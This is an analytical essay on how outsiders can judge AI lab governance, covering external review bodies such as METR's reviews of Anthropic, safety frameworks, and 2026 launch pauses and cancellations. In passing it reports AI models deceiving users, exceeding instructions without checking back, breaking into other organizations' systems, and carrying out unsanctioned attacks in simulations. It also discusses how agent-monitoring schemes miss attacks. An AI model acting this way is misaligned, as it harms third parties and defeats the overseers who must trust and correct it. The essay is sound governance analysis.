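Former employees can describe a lab only as it was when they left, and many have reasons to keep quiet. Some technology companies have invited outsiders to examine their decisions while work was under way. Google closed one such council nine days after announcing it, while Meta's outside board began overruling the company in 2021 and was still hearing cases five years later.

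### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2020 Meta created the Oversight Board, whose members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, to hear appeals against its decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. The board's work has little to do with catastrophic risks from AI, but it probably has the fullest public record of any outside body at a technology company.

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back when it dislikes a ruling, but it could decline to add more, which would slowly close the board.

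Meta picked the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board and chose the other original members together with them. The trustees, whom Meta also selected, formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings. This gives members more protection than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has from the chief executive, who appoints it.

The charter of Meta's Oversight Board requires Meta to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to reply to those publicly, normally within 60 days.

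A Cambodian case from 2023 shows the difference. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it was required to, but refused to suspend the accounts, which the board could only recommend.

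Meta and the board both count how many recommendations Meta carries out. The board's count is stricter because it separates changes that published information confirms from those that Meta only reports. In December 2025 the board said Meta had acted on about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That share is respectable, but it counts a request to translate a rule the same as a request to stop favoring important users. The board also has an interest in looking effective, and it could raise the percentage by recommending things Meta already wanted to do.

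The board's access to information is weaker than its power over posts. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook also said little about "cross-check", a program that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before they could be removed. The board learned how large the program was from press reports based on leaked documents, and then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Once it knew about the program, the board had some influence over it. It made 32 recommendations, and Meta accepted 26 of them at least in part.

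Meta can also change its rules without the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticized Meta for acting hastily and for not showing that it had studied the effects on human rights, but the board could not reverse the changes. The board was still active in January 2026, when it took up its first case about a permanent account ban.

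Creating Meta's Oversight Board was a substantive change, because Meta has restored and removed posts that it otherwise would not have. But the affected decisions are small. A similar panel at an AI lab might make the lab correct a chatbot's wrongful refusal to answer a question, but have no say in whether the next model was safe to release.

### Google, DeepMind and Axon

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on applying its AI principles. The council planned to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One of the other members withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

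Google closed the council under pressure from its own staff, so the closure doesn't show that it was hostile to outside advice. But Google had chosen the members and could have ignored their recommendations, so closing the council changed no product decision. A company that can end an oversight body in nine days, with no consequence beyond some embarrassment, gave up little control by creating it.

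DeepMind's founders tried to get something stronger. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the board's members or findings. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, like those nonprofit groups use, so that one company would not have sole control of very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had the most leverage before the sale, because afterwards Google owned the lab, paid its bills and had little to gain from giving up control.

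DeepMind did create one body that worked publicly. In 2016 it invited nine public figures to review its health care business and gave them a budget for their own investigations and the right to publish annual reports. Google took over the health business in 2018, which ended the panel without anyone having to dismiss the reviewers for criticizing the company.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 Axon followed its recommendation not to put face recognition in body cameras. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive then announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

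The members therefore seem to have had more influence by leaving than by voting. Axon had used their reputations to reassure the public, so their resignations counted against it. Advisers can resign only once, though, and resigning puts pressure on a company only if it cares what people think of it. Axon announced the pause just before the resignations became public, so the wider outcry may have mattered as much as the members did.

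### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers can also work without sitting on a board. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If METR lost Anthropic's goodwill, it would lose access to Anthropic's models but could continue operating.

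METR's conclusions don't bind Anthropic, so its influence depends on what it can see and say. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this argument. METR (2026) published the original review together with an updated one, which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR's written criticism had apparently led the company to revise its case.

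Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a more revealing review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. That report had raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

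The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring, which checks AI agents' actions for signs of harmful behavior, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even an honest lab can publish evidence that makes its safeguards look better than they are. Suppose a lab has ten pieces of evidence about its monitoring, seven describing attacks it caught and three describing attacks it missed. Publishing the three would show attackers how to get through, so the lab withholds them, and the public sees seven successes and no failures. Security often requires hiding weaknesses but seldom strengths, so outsiders should expect the unpublished evidence about safeguards to be somewhat worse than the published evidence.

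The size of the gap is hard to guess, and one review can't establish it for the whole industry. Anthropic's public report did include the unflattering disclosure that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors. But public markers alone can't establish whether a safeguard works, so an outsider should give extra weight to a reviewer who has read both versions and can say how they differ.

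### What METR could not publish

METR next made a more ambitious assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

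Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

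Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a description of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions made the work harder to check, as Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

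METR's earlier reviews assessed Anthropic's redactions, but its May review did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to leave out the private evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions in that report justified on balance and accurately marked, and in March 2026 METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report against four criteria. So when a lab publishes a redacted report with a reviewer's approval, it's worth checking whether the reviewer approved the redactions or only the conclusions.

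The public and private versions of the August risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats such acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

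### Is METR independent enough?

METR's terms improved in the autumn. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none affected their conclusions. But even an unused veto can mislead readers, because outsiders would not have known about a harsher review if Anthropic had blocked it.

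On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto publication of the risk analysis. This looks like a substantive gain in the power to investigate, but it did not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

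Preparing to share evidence with METR had already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

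*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

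Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banking is overstated. The charge that METR isn't independent is harder to support, because METR has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and a captured reviewer would have little reason to do that. Friendship may still soften a judgment without either side noticing, and METR's published criticisms can't rule that out. A second reviewer with different funders and friends would help more than a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

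The number of outside reviewers a lab announces is a poor guide to how much they can find out. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but pointed out that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

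### What to check in an outside body

The table compares the terms of these bodies. Google published too little about DeepMind's ethics board to include it.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the members | What binds the company | What it may see | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | At first Meta and the co-chairs, with trustees making the appointments | Rulings on individual posts | Case material, and answers that Meta may refuse | Meta, by not renewing the money |
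| Google's 2019 council | Google | Google | Nothing | What Google chose to show | Google, at once |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Initially Axon | Nothing | Products that Axon brought to it | Axon, or the members by resigning |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, plus free use of models | METR hires its staff, Anthropic invites METR | Nothing | Since October 2026, much of what an employee sees | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |

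One way to judge an outside body's binding power is by the largest decision it can reverse. For Meta's board, this is usually a decision about a single post. The other three bodies cannot reverse any decision. A lab that wanted to give an outside body real power over safety could let it delay a release for a fixed period, such as 30 days, to finish an investigation. The lab would still make the final decision, but it could not launch before the body had examined the release.

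Financial independence is easier to measure, because an outsider can estimate how long the body could keep working if the company stopped paying. Google's council could not have survived without Google, Meta's board could probably last until its trust ran out of money, and METR would keep its donors. But outside funding doesn't protect a reviewer's access to the company's work, so METR could survive a dispute with Anthropic and still have nothing left to review there.

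Access is most useful when reviewers can look for problems nobody has told them about. Meta's board could ask questions, but it didn't know enough about cross-check to ask the right ones. Someone with access to internal systems can come across such a program by accident. A useful sign is whether the body may publish the requests the company refused, as Meta's board did in the Trump case.

A published disagreement is the best evidence that a reviewer is free to disagree. It should concern something the company cares about and appear while there is still time to act on it. METR's reviews do well on the first criterion but less well on the second, because its criticism of the August report came out in October and November, when Anthropic's staff may already have been using newer models.

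Unlike a state attorney general, none of these bodies could compel a company to hand over evidence, and only Meta's had any protection against being shut down quickly. A lab could easily give its reviewers some protection by agreeing in advance that they may disclose publicly if it ends or narrows their access, and what they were examining at the time.

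## Safety rules and launch decisions when safety costs money

A lab loses little by inviting outside reviewers compared with giving up a product launch. A decision that visibly loses the lab money, time or competitive position for the sake of safety is therefore better evidence than a charter or a new council. The leading labs made several such decisions in the second half of 2026. OpenAI slowed its training in August and cancelled a model's release in September, and Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had put off training its next model. These decisions suggest that the companies' leaders cared about safety at the time, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could have stopped a chief executive who didn't.

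### Why the price matters

The table assumes that an outsider initially thinks a lab is as likely to be careful as careless. It uses invented numbers for the chance that each kind of lab would take a certain step in a given year. The last column shows how confident the outsider should be, after seeing the lab take that step, that the lab is careful. Because the starting odds are even, this is the careful lab's percentage divided by the sum of the careful and careless labs' percentages.

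| Step | Careful lab | Careless lab | Confidence that the lab is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety charter | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Delays a launch by a week and wins praise for it | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| Cancels a launch at a heavy cost | 30% | 3% | 91% |

Even a careful lab rarely cancels a launch, because most of its models are safe enough to sell. But a cancellation is evidence that a lab is careful, because a careless lab would almost never cancel. A short delay with good publicity is hardly better evidence than a charter, since a careless lab might want the headlines. Holding a model back is similarly weak evidence if the lab had a commercial reason to do so anyway.

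A costly decision is also mainly evidence about whoever made it. If a chief executive gives up a launch, we learn something about the chief executive but little about whether a board committee could have forced the same decision.

### Who can change or waive the rules

A written rule could make a lab pay for safety even when its managers would rather not, provided they can't easily change or waive it. At OpenAI, the chief executive can amend the Preparedness Framework unless the board reverses the change. Even without an amendment, the framework allows the chief executive to accept "any residual risks", and so the chief executive could approve a release that the Safety Advisory Group thought too dangerous.

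OpenAI also wrote an exception for competition into the framework. If another lab releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it does not need anyone outside the company to agree. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other lab.

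Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy handles the same argument differently. It requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a case that rests largely on rivals' models, so under the policy as written, Anthropic's chief executive can't waive the rules on competitive grounds alone. But the board approves amendments to the policy and only has to consult the trust about them, so it could presumably vote to remove the trust's approval right.

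### Changes made as a rule was about to apply

A lab learns the most about a safety rule when it is about to apply the rule, so even an honest lab will tend to amend its rules just when a change looks suspicious. The timing is a reason to look closely at what changed.

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk with safeguards in place was rated "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version dropped that limit. OpenAI can now release a model at the High level if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In June 2025, OpenAI described the steps it was taking as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The next month, it released the first model it treated as having reached that threshold.

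OpenAI's reason was that the old method, rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, was flawed. This is a fair criticism, because such tests can't detect safeguards outside the model, such as checking customers' identities or closing suspicious accounts. But the new standard depends much more on judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, calls the High standard "super vague" and objects that it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. The change was substantive because it let OpenAI release models that the old wording would have barred. Whether it weakened safety depends on how strictly the company applies the new standard, which outsiders can't easily see.

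Other changes in the same version were easier to miss. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and gave less priority to safety drills. Obsolete reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler noticed that OpenAI had dropped its earlier promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do well in risky fields such as bioengineering.

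Anthropic has also changed its rules shortly before a launch. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets out how well the company must protect a dangerous model from theft. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run the model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Stopping a skilled insider is very hard, and Anthropic may have originally promised too much. But it might well have failed the old standard, and changing it so late gave outsiders little time to object.

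Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, since a pause by the most careful lab could leave development to less careful ones. But the rule now depends on two judgments by the leaders it is supposed to restrain.

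### OpenAI's stricter rules and its enforceable ones

Since January 2026, a California law has given some of these promises legal force. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

OpenAI's framework for this purpose is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that audited OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer framework "a watered-down version" of the older one. The table compares the two frameworks on the points the critics raise and on some others.

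| Point | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt to development, but no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents, and models at the Critical level during development | Covers them "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
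| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threat models, dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Makes recommendations, with details left to the older framework |
| Size of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
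| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Amendments | Chief executive decides after the group's advice | Legal department oversees them, the board's safety committee sees material ones, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

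The critics are right that the newer framework does not commit OpenAI to halting development. It lets OpenAI approve continued development of a model when the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that OpenAI would otherwise stop, but an implied commitment would be hard to enforce. The critics are also right about internal use, which is a serious gap because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing.

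Their point about outside testing is weaker. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing and whether the testing is feasible, even though the word "will" sounds firm. A determined manager could avoid the testing under either text. The Safety Advisory Group is a mixed case, because the newer framework gives it a smaller role but refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on releases.

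In other respects the enforceable framework is broader. It covers much smaller disasters and adds manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. The coverage of manipulation is limited, because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no capability levels for it. The amendment procedure is a clearer improvement, at least for outsiders, who can expect a dated explanation of any material change.

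A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. In early 2026 critics claimed that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with High cyber capability. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses such a model widely inside the company. OpenAI said the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework OpenAI published in May has no equivalent requirement. The dispute may not have caused the omission, but a company's lawyers would have noticed the risk of putting a specific safeguard into an enforceable document.

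The penalty is small for a company whose nonprofit parent holds a stake worth close to $200 billion. A violation would matter more as a public embarrassment and as evidence in other lawsuits. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI might still violate the law if it claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't.

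OpenAI doesn't seem to have replaced either framework since. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, found that a September edit to the governance framework's page changed only the formatting and related links. The Preparedness Framework is more clearly out of date. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, it described its current practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but a description of practices is easier to change than a rule.

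### The slowdown of August 2026

On August 7, OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first time its rule for Critical models seriously applied. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed, because OpenAI had put off writing that part of the framework, expecting to update it before any model reached that level.

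On August 18, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra stayed paused while staff moved them to more secure systems, but some continued under the new controls. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, a few days before it formally placed Astra at Critical and released it.

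Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. The company could argue that it worked out the safeguards in August, applied them, and described them publicly before it classified the model as Critical. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised measures it should have set in advance. The objection seems right about the purpose of the rule, because a standard the company writes while a valuable model is waiting is more likely to fit what the company can manage in a few weeks. Still, the rule probably had some effect, since OpenAI cited the framework in its announcements and stopped part of the work.

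Besides losing time to the slowdown, OpenAI spent computing power on monitoring when it could have used that power to serve customers. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI also limited Astra's cyber abilities and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Ongoing monitoring is better evidence of substantive safety governance than a single pause because the company has to keep choosing to do it, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI still does.

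OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to act. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Even a careless management might have paid for better isolation, but it would have had less reason to hold back its largest training run or to announce that it was doing so.

Like the September launch announcements, the August 18 announcement doesn't identify who made the decisions. It does describe a new power for staff below the executives. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This could be a substantive change, because staff on duty would no longer need to persuade an executive before stopping an experiment. That depends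 on whether an executive can overrule them, which OpenAI has not explained.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back.

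*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to make its technology look impressively dangerous, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Their reaction makes a publicity stunt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

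The cancellation had a limited cost. OpenAI went without an improved product for some weeks, until it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It kept most of the training because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have hesitated to sell it. The cancellation is therefore better evidence that OpenAI takes its alignment tests seriously than that it would give up a well-behaved model that could help someone build a weapon.

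The decision is also hard to connect to a published rule. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but not for deception, which it treats mainly as something that could undermine safeguards. The "bar" that the model missed seems to have been internal. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Without a published standard, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much worse the cancelled model was than Astra, or would notice if the company lowered the bar for the next one.

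Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government required it. The head of safety systems explained it publicly, which suggests that the safety staff's findings mattered, but it isn't known who inside OpenAI made the decision. She may have persuaded Sam Altman, the Safety and Security Committee may have insisted, or everyone may have agreed as soon as the results came in.

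### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's decision had the least obvious trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

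The timing makes the decision more persuasive. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only ten days earlier, and new shareholders rarely welcome a delay to the next product. The company also risked losing its lead over competitors on some measures. But smaller-scale research continued, and chips that aren't pretraining a model can do other useful work, so the company lost less than six weeks' worth of output. The announcement may also have pleased employees and regulators, who had heard many warnings about AI that autumn.

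The training delay seems to have been much longer than the time by which it postponed dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). It estimated a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Part of the reason is probably that research continued during the delay and that one company's pause doesn't stop its rivals.

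This small estimate of the time the world gained doesn't make the delay insincere, since Anthropic's sacrifice is still evidence of its motives. The six weeks could also be worth more than the forecast suggests if the company uses them to fix a security weakness, because the estimate measures only the postponement. But the small estimate does show why a costly decision shouldn't count as an effective one without further evidence.

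It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy required any of this. On November 10 the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. The delay might also fall under Anthropic's February 2026 promise to slow down if it was ahead and the danger was significant. Or Amodei may simply have thought the delay was wise. It is also unclear what part the board or the trust played. The trust's directors could have asked for the delay, but the chief executive would probably have announced it either way.

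Anthropic paused even though, nine months earlier, it had given up the rule that came closest to requiring such a pause. A lab's rules can weaken while its managers remain cautious, so an outsider who looks only at the rules or only at the conduct gets an incomplete view.

### A cautious management or a working veto

Management can usually end a pause it chose to begin. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The company had published no test that the run had to pass first, and no outsider had to agree. It may have had excellent evidence that restarting was safe, but the same arrangement would have let a less cautious chief executive restart the run after one day or never pause it at all.

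Oversight might still have influenced the three decisions. A chief executive may cancel a launch that a committee would have blocked anyway, and Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee twice requested a delay makes this more plausible at OpenAI. Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of the directors who could dismiss Amodei, so he has some reason to keep the trustees content. Neither possibility is strong evidence that oversight mattered, because a chief executive who cared about safety would have acted the same way without it.

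To separate the two explanations, a lab would have to publish, for each serious delay, who first asked for it, whether management agreed, which rule applied, and who decided that work could resume. A yearly count of delays would not be enough. If management proposed every delay itself, the record would support only the weaker conclusion that the current managers are careful.

Jackson would rather not depend on either. He argues that a private company has too much to gain from a launch to judge its safety, and that even if OpenAI continues to behave well, its competitors may not. A government with the power to refuse a release would at least be independent of the lab's management. But it would need the staff and access to judge a model properly, or it might approve whatever paperwork the lab sent.

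Until labs publish such records, the public evidence will probably make management look more important than it is. A company gains goodwill by announcing a pause it chose, but looks reckless if people learn that a committee had to impose one.

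## How to judge a reorganization from outside: OpenAI's changes of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive, and its head of safety left. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this. To judge whether any power shifted, outsiders have a leaked memo, a disputed newspaper report, a few sentences from a spokesperson, and the company's conduct since. They seldom get much more evidence than that when a lab reorganizes, so a fixed method for assessing it helps.

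### The procedure

1. Answer the six questions about governance powers twice, once for the old structure and once for the new. Write "unknown" where there is no evidence, instead of guessing from a job title.
2. Find the document with the greatest legal force that bears on the change, and check whether anyone amended it. An agreement with a state counts for more than a published policy, and a policy counts for more than a memo.
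3. List the tasks that the old team or officer performed, and look for the person who performs each one now. Ignore the names of teams.
4. Weigh the visible markers by asking how often each would appear if the change were only cosmetic.
5. Write down a prediction with a date, a probability and the kind of source that will settle it.
6. Check again after the next decision in which safety costs the lab something.

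The "before" answers need as much evidence as the "after" ones, because people tend to remember an abolished structure as stronger than it was. The prediction has to come before the next conflict, since afterwards people can fit almost any outcome to their opinion. For example, if the lab delays a launch, its admirers will credit the new structure and its critics will say the models have become more dangerous.

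### What one marker is worth

Suppose an outsider looks at 200 reorganizations, half substantive and half cosmetic (all numbers here are invented). In 60 of the substantive cases and 20 of the cosmetic ones, the lab publishes the name of a person who can refuse a launch. Finding such a name raises the probability that a reorganization is substantive from 50% to 75% (60 out of 80).

Labs also often promise that safety work will continue. If they do so in 90 of the substantive cases and 80 of the cosmetic ones, the promise raises the probability that a reorganization is substantive to only 53% (90 out of 170).

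| Invented marker | Seen in substantive changes | Seen in cosmetic changes | Probability of substance if present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab names a person who can refuse a launch | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Lab promises that safety work will continue | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

Nearly every lab promises continuity, so the promise is almost uninformative when a lab makes it. A lab that doesn't make it stands out, which is why the last column treats a missing promise as being as informative as the absence of a named person.

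The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one reorganization in five were substantive, the named person would raise the probability from 20% to 43%. Even odds are a reasonable start because large American companies in the 1980s left about half of their new incentive plans unused, but nobody has counted the equivalent for AI labs. The percentages for each marker are guesses as well. Stating them is still useful because an outsider impressed by a new safety council then has to ask how many labs would have announced one anyway.

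### Markers that come from the same event

A published name like the one above multiplies the odds by three. Three such markers give odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, only if the markers are independent. This means that among substantive changes, the presence of one marker doesn't make the others more likely, and the same is true among cosmetic changes.

Markers are rarely independent. A lab that names the responsible person will often publish the procedure in the same announcement, because the same staff wrote both. Suppose 54 of the 60 substantive cases with a named person also come with a published procedure, as do 15 of the 20 cosmetic cases with a named person. The probability that a reorganization with both markers is substantive is then 54 out of 69, or 78%. Treating the second marker as independent and as strong as the first would have given 90%.

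A single event can also produce several pieces of bad news. When a head of safety leaves, the company appoints an interim successor, a deputy may leave too, and several journalists write about it. An outsider who counts each of these as separate evidence will soon be nearly certain of a conclusion that rests on one resignation.

### When labs know what outsiders look for

Suppose critics start praising labs that name a person who can refuse a launch. Labs making cosmetic changes will then name one too. If the share of cosmetic changes with this marker rises from 20% to 50%, finding it raises the probability that a change is substantive to only 55%, instead of 75%.

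Some imitation is harmless. If a lab gives its head of safety a real veto just to please journalists, a later head of safety may still use it. Imitation becomes a problem when a lab can copy only the visible part, such as by appointing a head of safety who has no veto or putting up a web page for a committee that never meets.

Labs can also avoid markers that look bad. Newspapers have covered each safety team that OpenAI dissolved, so any lab has a reason to keep a team's name while moving its work and people elsewhere.

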